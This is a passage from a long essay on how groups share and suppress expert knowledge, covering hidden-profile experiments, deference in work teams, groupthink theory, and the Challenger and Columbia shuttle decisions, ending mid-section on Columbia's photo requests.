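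This approach has drawbacks. Everyone has to examine the work and write down their view before the meeting, since few people can accurately reconstruct what they would have thought without hearing the others. The organization also has to decide what to do with a lone warning. If eight of nine independent tests indicate safety and one indicates danger, the part is almost certainly safe, but the chance of danger is still about 1 in 378. If the acceptable-risk threshold is 1 in 1,000, that is too high to launch, so a majority vote is a poor way to make the launch decision even though it is a good way to guess whether the part is safe.

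### Facts that only one person knows

Experiments on "hidden profiles" show that group discussion often fails to bring out what the members know. In a hidden profile, the members' combined information favors one option, but each member's share of it favors another.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four university students to choose a student body president from three invented candidates. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. Each profile also included enough neutral details to total 16 items. In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones, along with a selection of facts that favored B or C. The members of these groups still had all the facts between them, and the researchers had warned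 them that their descriptions might differ.

| What each member read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Partial descriptions favoring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Partial descriptions, half favoring B and half C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Members were slightly less likely to prefer A after discussion than before, although discussion was supposed to correct the partial descriptions. Of the 38 groups with partial descriptions, 18% chose A, compared with 83% of the 18 fully informed groups. Groups initially split between B and C did no better, though Stasser and Titus had expected the split to lead to a more thorough discussion. All seven groups that chose A despite the partial descriptions happened to have at least two members who favored A from the start.

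Stasser and Titus proposed two reasons. People mostly argue for the option they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four people know comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Groups therefore tend to repeat what everybody knows, for the same reason that four independent reviewers are more likely than one to catch a flaw.

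A third of the students who had read everything initially preferred someone other than the "best" candidate, so the choice may have been partly a matter of taste. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) dealt with this by giving each characteristic a score and paying participants for choosing the highest-scoring candidate. Groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

The result has held up well. A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod covered 65 studies and 3,189 groups from 25 years of this research. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. The hidden-profile groups talked far more about what everyone knew than about what only one person knew. Groups did better when they discussed more of the unshared facts. Whether they met in person or communicated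 by computer made no difference.

A group may miss the best option even when every fact is mentioned. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates, then had them read a discussion in which all the facts came out. People whose first information had been misleading hardly ever found the best candidate, even with no group present to hurry them or press them to agree. They tended to interpret the new facts to suit their first choice. This is a good reason for specialists to share facts before anyone states a preference.

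Groups seem to do better when they think the question has a definite answer. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students read a murder mystery and then discussed it. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the murderer, and others believed they did not. When each crucial clue was known to only one member, the groups that thought they could solve the case were more likely to do so. Engineers usually think a question about a seal has a right answer, so they may share more information than students choosing a president. Engineers at a launch review also know which colleagues to ask about rubber, whereas nobody in these experiments had a specialty.

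That helps least when one specialist has a fact that belongs to another's field, like the supplier's news about the production batch. The seals engineer has no reason to ask the software engineer about it, and the software engineer may assume the seals group already knows. To find such facts, a manager has to ask all the specialists what they have heard about one another's parts, as well as what they think of their own.

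### Who defers to whom in work teams

So far, the reviewers have known how accurate their colleagues are, but in practice people have to judge that from what they can see. Bunderson (2003), in *Recognizing and utilizing expertise in work groups*, studied how members of self-managed production teams at a large American technology company made such judgments. He distinguished cues that bear on the task, such as experience and education, from general signs of social status, such as gender and ethnicity.

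Team members used both task-related cues and general status to judge who was expert. Task-related cues better predicted whom people regarded as expert in teams that had been together longer and shared decisions more widely. General status counted for more in newer teams and in those where a few people made the decisions. Teams performed better when their most influential members had the most relevant experience and education. The study was observational, so part of this link may exist because good performance helped teams discover who their experts were.

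Bunderson also found two routes to influence, a reputation for expertise and a formal leadership role, according to his university's summary, *Work groups perform best when expertise is judged from task-relevant cues* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2004). Gender and similar characteristics affected influence only by changing how expert a person seemed. This bias is hard to notice in oneself, because someone who gives too little weight to a young engineer's warning may sincerely believe they are following the better expert.

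For *Who Defers to Whom and Why?* (2015), Aparna Joshi and Andrew Knight studied pairs of colleagues in multidisciplinary research and development teams. People deferred both to colleagues whose contributions they valued and to colleagues they felt close to. Deference based on contributions was associated with better team performance, and deference based on closeness with worse performance.

Neither study measured whether teams caught rare dangers, and a production team gets far more feedback about who is right than a launch review does. The findings probably understate the difficulty for reviews. A review often involves people who have worked together only briefly, under a manager who makes the final decision. Bunderson found that people relied more on general status under those conditions.

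### Groupthink

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, introduced his theory of groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) and revised it in 1982. He used the term for cases where a close group's drive for agreement overrides its appraisal of the alternatives. His main examples were American foreign-policy failures, including the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with decisions he thought had gone well, such as the Marshall Plan to rebuild Europe and the handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

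The most important condition in Janis's theory is cohesion, meaning that members value belonging to the group. He thought cohesion was dangerous when the group was also cut off from outside opinion, had a leader who promoted a favorite option, lacked a methodical way to compare options, or consisted of people with similar backgrounds. He thought stress increased the danger, particularly when members saw little hope of finding anything better than the leader's choice or had recently failed at something.

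Janis listed eight symptoms. The examples here are invented.

| Symptom | What it might look like in a launch review |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | "We have flown thirty times and never lost one." |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Nobody asks whether the crew knows about the risk |
| Collective rationalization | The team finds an excuse for each odd test result |
| Stereotypes of outsiders | "That supplier complains about everything." |
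| Pressure on dissenters | The manager asks a doubter whose side they are on |
| Self-censorship | An engineer hides a doubt so as not to seem disloyal |
| Illusion of unanimity | Everyone takes silence for agreement |
| Self-appointed "mindguards" | A deputy keeps a worrying memo from the manager |

Janis predicted that these symptoms would lead to seven defects in decision-making. According to an article in The Psychologist, he expected such groups to consider only a few alternatives, ignore new information about the risks of their choice, and avoid information about the merits of options they had rejected. He also expected them to make little use of experts, fail to plan for failure, and not examine their own objectives properly. He thought these defects would make a bad outcome more likely, but not certain.

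People have since applied the theory to many other disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. But The Psychologist points out that Janis relied on case studies, and that researchers have used the word "groupthink" in at least four senses. His case studies are a weak test of the theory because he already knew how the decisions had turned out when he looked for symptoms. If the Bay of Pigs invasion had succeeded, the same meetings might have looked confident and united.

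The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried a more systematic test in 1979 by scoring the public statements of leaders involved in decisions that Janis had discussed. Leaders in the groupthink cases described the issues in simpler terms and spoke more favorably of the United States and its allies than the other leaders did, as the theory would suggest, but they did not stereotype their opponents more. Public statements, however, are an indirect guide to what happens in private meetings.

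In experiments, groups tend to discuss less and decide worse when a leader promotes an option early. Outside threats, particularly time pressure, also seem to produce some symptoms of groupthink. The results for cohesion, the condition Janis considered most important, are much less consistent. In a 1985 experiment with teams of college students, Carrie Leana found that directive leaders reduced the number of alternatives their teams discussed, as Janis had predicted. But members of less cohesive teams held back more information than members of cohesive ones, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with friends than with strangers.

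Few researchers tested groupthink theory in its first decades. Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, a textbook chapter, counts fewer than two dozen studies of the phenomenon between 1972 and 1998. Esser (1998) reviewed the historical cases and laboratory tests in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, and concluded that the theory had considerable value as a source of ideas and that the body of evidence was small but growing. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, examined how researchers had responded to the evidence and what it implied for testing such a complicated theory. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables, with mixed results.

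In *So Right It's Wrong* (2005), Robert Baron argued that self-censorship and premature agreement are common in ordinary groups, including many that meet few of Janis's conditions. His account seems to fit the experiments better than the original theory does. It also makes groupthink less useful for explaining a particular disaster, because an investigator would probably find some of the symptoms in meetings that turned out well.

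### Silence without pressure to agree

Unlike groupthink, a cascade doesn't require pressure to agree, whether from a leader or from members' wish to belong. Even if the four people in the launch review worked in different cities, disliked one another and signed by email, the last three could approve a flawed design because they reasonably thought the first had checked it.

Another difference is that Janis expected groups to underuse experts, while the signers in the invented review each relied heavily on experts in other fields. More respect for expertise might have helped some of the presidential advisers Janis wrote about, but it would not have helped anyone in the launch review learn about the new rubber.

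An anonymous ballot can help a manager tell which problem a group has. If members are hiding doubts because objecting would be unpleasant, some of those doubts should appear when nobody can identify the doubters. If members have deferred, the ballot will probably be unanimous again, because they believe the launch is safe. To learn more, the manager has to ask members what they thought before hearing from the others and what they examined themselves.

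Pressure and sincere deference require different remedies. A manager who welcomes objections may help a group under pressure a lot, but reviewers who have sincerely deferred have no objections to offer. They need time to examine the work and a place to record what they find. Adding a box to the review form will not help frightened reviewers much if they expect to suffer for filling it in.

Both problems can affect the same person. Objecting in a meeting is unpleasant, and "she knows more about this than I do" is a comfortable and often correct reason not to. An engineer may not know whether the unpleasantness or the colleague's expertise kept them quiet. A manager would therefore be unwise to conclude from a relaxed and friendly meeting that everyone with a concern has mentioned it.

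## The Challenger launch decision, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission to investigate, and its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traced the loss to rubber seals in a joint of the right booster rocket. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold. Their managers reversed the advice, and the NASA officials in charge of the launch never heard about it.

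### The joint and its two rings

Each booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. At the field joints, which crews assembled at the launch site, the rim of one segment fitted into a groove in the rim of the next. Two O-rings of Viton, a synthetic rubber, ran around each joint, one behind the other, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. At ignition, pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring was supposed to seal the gap.

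In a 1977 test, pressure bent the two sides of the joint apart instead of pressing them together. Thiokol did not expect this to cause significant problems. But Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He wrote two more warnings, which his branch chief signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

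The two rings were therefore not independent, because the same bending that made it harder for the primary ring to seal could also leave the secondary ring loose in its groove. By late 1982, tests had convinced Marshall's managers that the secondary ring was not a dependable backup once pressure reached 40% of its expected maximum. NASA reclassified the joint from "Criticality 1R", where the R meant it had a backup, to "Criticality 1". NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters approved a waiver in March 1983. Several of the managers responsible still believed the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases, and documents at both organizations still used the old classification years later.

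### How erosion became acceptable

Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The top-level review for the next flight did not mention the erosion. When a flight in February 1984 damaged two more rings, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% and kept flying.

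In January 1985 a shuttle launched after several very cold days, with its O-rings at a calculated 53°F, the lowest for any launch up to then. In two field joints, hot gas blew past the primary ring before it sealed (engineers call this blow-by) and blackened the grease behind it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the joints, thought this was much worse than the earlier damage. A ring that has already sealed can lose some rubber and still hold, but if a ring seals late, hot gas streams past it until it closes the gap.

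Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made blow-by more likely, and that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". Its analysis took up 18 pages at Marshall's review of the next flight. At the final review at headquarters, it was replaced by a single page that did not mention temperature.

Thiokol then tested how quickly a compressed ring springs back when the metal around it moves. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

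A flight that April damaged a ring in a nozzle joint, which had a different design, to a depth of 0.171 inches. This was nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the ring had never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a "launch constraint", which was supposed to require a review of the problem before every flight until someone resolved it, but he waived it for each of the next six flights. In July, Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that the same failure in a field joint would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". In August, managers from Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good secondary seal was "most critical" and that it was safe to keep flying.

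Thiokol set up a team to redesign the joint, but its members complained that they could not get help from the rest of the company. In December, one of them, Brian Russell, recommended closing the erosion problem in NASA's tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the Commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the idea, but the staff who ran the system had marked the problem as closed by mistake. His colleague Lawrence Wear said a quality representative did not raise the problem at the reviews for Challenger because it had been marked closed, though the final closing entry came on January 23, eight days after the main review. The certificates for the flight formed a stack several inches thick but did not mention trouble with the rings.

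### The teleconference of January 27

Wear, a NASA manager, was the first to ask about the cold. At about 1 p.m. on January 27, after high winds had delayed the launch by a day, he asked a Thiokol manager whether the company had any concerns about the forecast, according to the Rogers Commission. Engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah met that afternoon and were alarmed. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, asked them to prepare a recommendation and said it should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

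The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. and involved 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly said that sealing a joint with cold rubber was like trying to shove a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Someone objected that a flight in October 1985 had also had blow-by with its rings at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the blow-by on the 53°F flight had been far worse. When others asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't, but that the cold was "away from goodness". Lund then presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F.

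Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, for his view. Kilminster deferred to the engineers and said he could not recommend launching. Mulloy disagreed with the engineers' reading of the data. He thought the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not, and he had two tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, though in a test rig and not a real joint. He also objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

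Lund testified that this reaction "made me ponder of what I'd missed". He had worked with Marshall's staff for years, and their confidence was some evidence that he had overlooked something. But Hardy had just said he would rely on Thiokol, so the two men were partly depending on each other without having learned anything new about how the rings would behave at 26°F.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk in private, and Thiokol muted its line for about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, who had run the tests on cold rubber, used photographs and a sketch to argue against launching, and stopped when they felt that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins,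 agreed to recommend launching.

One of the managers' reasons was a test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it, well over twice the worst erosion in any field joint. But Boisjoly's main worry was that a cold ring would seal too late, which the test did not address. The managers also counted on the secondary ring, which NASA had officially stopped treating as a backup three years earlier.

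Lund later explained that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove that the motor would fail, so Lund gave way. But Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) quote testimony from Russell, who remembered the call as much like any other readiness review. Marshall's managers often questioned contractors hard. Mulloy and Hardy may not have meant to reverse the burden of proof, but Lund behaved as though they had.

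About ten engineers were in the room in Utah. Boisjoly recalled that none of them spoke in favor of launching, though some said later that they would have supported the decision. The silence of the engineers other than Boisjoly and Thompson could have meant agreement, deference or obedience, and nobody asked them which it was. Boisjoly obeyed without deferring. He still thought the launch was dangerous, but he said nothing when the call resumed because he believed managers had the right to decide after hearing the engineers.

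At about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it. The NASA staff had heard Thiokol's head of engineering advise against launching, and now heard a program manager advise in favor. They took the new recommendation as the view of the whole company, including its engineers. Hardy indicated to the Commission that he would not have recommended launching if he had known how many Thiokol engineers were still opposed.

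Mulloy and Reinartz had less excuse for the misunderstanding. While Thiokol's line was on mute, McDonald, who was in the room with them in Florida, argued that nobody had shown the whole motor to work below 40°F. After the call he argued again for a delay, and said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. They told him it was not his concern and they would pass his points on. That night they called Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, and discussed the ice on the launch pad and rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings.

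### Who knew before the launch

| Official | Position | What he had heard |
|---|---|---|
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Booster and shuttle managers at Marshall | The teleconference and McDonald's objections, but not the private discussion in Utah |
| Hardy | Deputy director of science and engineering at Marshall | The teleconference, but not the private discussion |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall | Some Thiokol staff had wanted a 53°F limit, but everyone had since agreed to launch |
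| Aldrich | Head of the shuttle program | Nothing about Thiokol's objections |
| Jesse Moore | Head of space flight at NASA headquarters | Nothing about Thiokol's objections |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing about Thiokol's objections |

That evening Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, had suggested alerting Aldrich, but Reinartz decided against it. Mulloy testified that the dispute was a matter for his own level of management, since NASA had no temperature limit for the joint and Thiokol had settled the question. Thomas told the Commission that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about the dispute. Lucas relied on Kilminster's signature, but said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

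The same morning, another contractor failed to get its doubts across. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, worried that ice from the launch tower might damage the orbiter. Rocco Petrone, the head of its shuttle division, told his staff in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it was unsafe to fly. At a 9 a.m. meeting, his staff said that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe. NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not take this as a "no-go", and Aldrich went ahead after NASA's own engineers calculated that the ice would miss the orbiter. Ice did not cause the accident. The Commission called Rockwell's message ambiguous, but also criticized NASA for apparently expecting a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe.

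### What the flight records showed

According to the Rogers Commission, the managers that night considered temperature only for flights with damaged rings. Seven earlier flights had damage in their field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. That list shows no obvious pattern because it leaves out the undamaged flights, all of which launched at 66°F or above. The first row of this table is the Commission's comparison of all the flights, and the other two are counts from the flight-by-flight list in its report.

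| Joints and flights counted | Damaged at 63°F or below | Damaged at 66°F or above |
|---|---|---|
| Field joints, all flights | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 |
| Field joints, flights since February 1984 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |
| Field and nozzle joints, all flights | 4 of 4 | 10 of 20 |

"Damaged" here includes signs of heating, and one of the 20 warmer flights lost its boosters at sea before anyone could inspect them.

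The second row deals with another possible cause of the damage. In February 1984, NASA doubled the air pressure it used to check field joints for leaks. The higher pressure could blow holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. All four cold flights came after the change, so the leak check might have explained their damage. But cold flights did much worse even among the 15 flights that had the new check. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the six damaged flights among the 15 would include all four cold ones would be 1 in 91.

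The third row shows that rings in the nozzle joints were damaged in all kinds of weather, so engineers who had followed the problem for years might not have thought of temperature first.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the 23 flights with data to estimate the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F, the joint temperature when Challenger launched, and at about 2% at 60°F. The 13% is uncertain because no earlier shuttle had flown with its joints below 53°F, so the estimate extends the trend by 22 degrees. Waiting for a warmer day would have made the launch much safer, but a 2% risk, or 1 in 50, is still high. The University of Waterloo has used the article's introduction to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

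### The dispute over the engineers' charts

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, blamed the engineers' charts. None of the 13 charts compared temperature with damage across all the flights. They left out the flights without damage and gave temperatures for only two of the 24 flights. Tufte also thought it was a mistake to emphasize blow-by, because both of those flights had it, including the one at 75°F, but they differed sharply in erosion. If the engineers had shown a simple graph of damage against temperature, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

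Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn the graph because they did not have the temperatures, which Boisjoly had requested in September 1985 along with other data and never received. They add that blow-by was the right thing to emphasize because the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal in time. On the 53°F flight, black grease covered arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around two joints, while the 75°F flight left lighter gray marks over 30 to 40 degrees. Robison and colleagues admit that two flights are weak evidence of a trend, but they say the engineers were making a more modest point, that nobody should launch so far outside past experience when the cause of the damage was unknown.

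Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but his lack of data is a good answer to the charge of incompetence. The article's claim that Tufte confused air temperatures with ring temperatures is less convincing, since the Commission also lists a joint temperature for every flight. Tufte was right that the complete data made a much better case than the charts. A field-joint ring had eroded at 58°F on the flight of January 12, 1986, just over two weeks before the launch decision, and the charts did not give that flight's temperature.

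Tufte is much too confident that a graph would have stopped the launch. Thiokol had already told Marshall in February 1985 that cold made blow-by more likely, and Marshall had continued to fly. Mulloy could also have responded to a graph by citing his tests at 30°F. NASA and Thiokol were both responsible for producing such a graph. The Commission found that neither had analyzed the flight history carefully enough to notice the effect of temperature.

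### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

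The 24 successful flights were barely evidence for one of these figures over the other. If the true risk were 1 in 100, there would be a 79% chance of 24 successes in a row. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should have been only about 56% confident in the managers' figure after those flights. Other rockets were a better guide. A NASA range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24, and Feynman thought that great care might reduce the rate to a little under 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be close to 1.

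Engineers also disagreed with one another, so a manager who had decided to trust them would still have had to choose which ones. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the shuttle's main engines, estimated the engines' risk of failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at Marshall estimated it at 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who advised NASA put it at 1 or 2 in 100.

Feynman also objected to a claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three." The claim was based on gas having eroded them to only a third of the depth at which they would fail. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under normal load, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. He compared relying on past flights to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

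### Managers overruling engineers

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation "at the urging of Marshall and contrary to the views of its engineers", to accommodate a major customer. It also blamed Marshall for keeping serious problems to itself. This interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center.

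The record of the private discussion in Utah supports the Commission well. Mason called for a management decision, two engineers objected, and four managers decided without polling the rest. The evidence about motive is weaker. Lund and Mason described a calm discussion of the facts, and Mason said that NASA's criticism had not affected him much. Both had strong reason to say so after the accident, but Lund's account of wondering what he had missed is plausible and unflattering to him.

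The explanation that managers overruled engineers fits Marshall's side of the call less well. Hardy held a senior engineering post there, and he testified that none of the key advisers he consulted during the break disagreed with him. The Commission found that at least some of Marshall's engineers shared Thiokol's doubts, but the dispute was still partly between engineers. The explanation also does not account for why the same engineers and managers had let the shuttle fly with damaged rings for years.

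### Groupthink

James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer (1989) looked for signs of groupthink in the Commission's report. They coded statements as evidence for or against the conditions and symptoms in Irving Janis's theory and found that the balance shifted toward groupthink in the 24 hours before launch. Gregory Moorhead, Richard Ference and Chris Neck (1991) argued that the launch decision fit the theory's main conditions and symptoms, and proposed adding time pressure and leadership style as factors that make groupthink more likely.

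Some of this fits. Mason and Hardy put pressure on people who disagreed, Boisjoly stayed silent at the end, and Marshall's managers took the silence on the line as agreement. But the participants were not a close group. They worked for a government agency and its contractor in three states, and had argued about this joint since 1977. The participants in Utah all knew that Boisjoly and Thompson objected. NASA got the false impression of unanimity largely because Thiokol had muted its telephone.

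Esser and Lindoerfer's method is more systematic than Janis's case studies but has the same weakness, because the Commission's report was also written to explain a known disaster. A fair test would need equally detailed records of launch decisions that turned out well.

### Vaughan's normalization of deviance

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, began her research expecting to find that managers had broken safety rules under pressure. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules. She explained the decision by a process that began years before the teleconference, which she called the normalization of deviance. Each time the rings came back damaged, engineers and managers analyzed the damage, found a reason to consider it acceptable, recorded the reason and flew again. They came to expect damage that had once surprised them, and it took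 a larger surprise to worry them the next time.

The engineers took a full part in this. According to Robison and colleagues, Thiokol's engineers judged after the January 1985 flight that blow-by would limit itself and was a tolerable risk. Russell gave 17 reasons for closing the erosion problem, and McDonald sent NASA the formal request to close it seven weeks before he argued so hard in Florida for a delay. Some engineers were more worried. Robert Ebeling, who managed the final assembly of the motors, told colleagues that Thiokol should stop shipping them until it had fixed the joint, but he told the Rogers Commission that he had not said so "to the right people".

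Vaughan gave two further reasons why the pattern lasted. One was a culture of production, in which people treated tight schedules, limited budgets and imperfect parts as normal conditions of the job, so engineers took risks without being ordered to. The other was that Marshall expected engineers to support their arguments with numbers. Boisjoly's strong but unquantified worry therefore counted for little, even though nobody had numbers showing that the joint was safe at 26°F.

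The second was structural secrecy, her term for the way an organization's division of work and reporting channels keep people from seeing a problem, without anyone meaning to hide it. One example is the reduction of 18 pages to one. Another is that Marshall did not classify erosion as an anomaly, so Aldrich's office received no anomaly reports about it. Aldrich told the Rogers Commission that he might have noticed the trouble when Marshall ordered new casings to test changes to the joint, but the money for them did not pass through his office.

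Vaughan's claim about rules fits the night before the launch better than it fits the summer of 1985. Waivers were a formal NASA procedure, and Mulloy could plausibly argue that the rules did not require him to tell Aldrich about the teleconference. But NASA did require project managers to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and the Rogers Commission found that nobody had reported this one. Still, if Vaughan is mostly right, following the existing rules more strictly would not have been enough to prevent the accident.

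Unlike the other two explanations, her theory shows why so many careful people accepted the erosion. It explains the final reversal less well. That evening Thiokol's engineers broke with the habit of accepting the risk, and for about two hours their company officially opposed the launch. Hardy had said that he would not go against Thiokol, so if Lund had kept to his first recommendation, Challenger would probably not have launched the next morning.

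## The Columbia debris assessment, 2003

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. On February 1 the shuttle broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reprints many of the e-mails, logs and meeting transcripts from the days between, when engineers tried to find out what the foam had done.

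The shuttle's heat shield included fragile tiles on the underside of the wings and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard composite, that formed the wings' front edges. The foam had breached the front edge of one wing near the eighth panel. During re-entry, hot air came through the breach and melted the aluminum structure inside.

NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, but debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight. Staff came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights, much as they had accepted eroded O-rings before Challenger. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster rocket, and managers approved further flights before anyone had found the cause. Linda Ham, who led the Mission Management Team for Columbia's flight, had attended the review that approved them. On January 21, with Columbia in orbit, she wrote that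 the rationale for flying "was lousy then and still is".

### The strike and the team that studied it

NASA's photo analysts noticed the strike on January 17. It was larger than any they had seen, but none of their cameras showed the point of impact clearly. Their chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, about having the military photograph the wing in orbit. NASA had a long-standing procedure for such requests but had rarely used it, according to a NASA teaching case (2011).

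Engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, formed a Debris Assessment Team. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance led the team. Under NASA's procedures it should have become a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and a reporting line to the shuttle's managers. It never got that status, and the Board found that managers gave it no guidance except a deadline of January 24.

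### The Crater model

Boeing's analysts estimated the damage with an equation called Crater. Apollo engineers had devised the original in 1966 for impacts by micrometeoroids, and others adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. It gives the depth *p* to which debris penetrates a tile:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V\*)^(2/3) ÷ (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

L, d and ρ_P are the debris's length, diameter and density. V is its speed at right angles to the surface, V\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. If nothing else changes, a piece of the same shape but three times as wide penetrates three times as deep.

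The constant 0.0195 came from experiments in which pieces no larger than three cubic inches struck single tiles. The team's largest estimate for Columbia's foam was 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times that volume. The Board later estimated the foam's volume at 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times the largest test volume.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which could have meant a hole burning through the wing. The team discounted the result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests and did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. These were reasonable points about small pieces of debris, but nobody had tested whether Crater also overestimated the damage from large ones.

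The coating added to the uncertainty. According to one of the team's slides, a three-cubic-inch piece of foam starts to penetrate it at about 200 feet per second. The foam that hit the wing was moving at about 750 feet per second relative to it. If the foam struck at an angle of 15 degrees, its speed perpendicular to the surface was 194 feet per second, and at 20 degrees it was 257. A difference of a few degrees could therefore determine whether a small piece broke the coating at all, and no one could tell from the tests what the threshold was for a piece hundreds of times larger.

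The analysts noted at the bottom of the same slide that they were outside the tested range, but according to the Board, they did not fully understand how this affected the prediction. The engineer who ran Crater was formally trained but had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here. Boeing had just moved the work from Huntington Beach, California, to Houston, and this was the first flight on which the California engineers were not directly involved. Nobody asked them for help, although a review in October 2002 had predicted that the move would increase the risk to shuttle flights. NASA's engineers were unfamiliar with Crater and relied on Boeing to interpret it.

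For the carbon panels, the analysts used a similar equation based on tests in 1984 with ice cylinders of about 2.3 cubic inches. It indicated that debris would penetrate at angles above 15 degrees. Only one of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting a panel, at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that the foam would not get through because foam is less dense than ice. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but they did no further analysis of the panels. The news outlet Today reported that, during the investigation, a Board member found no record of NASA ever testing foam against the panels.

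### Three requests for photographs

Everyone on the team wanted pictures of the wing, since the danger depended on exactly where the foam had hit. By January 21 three requests were under way.

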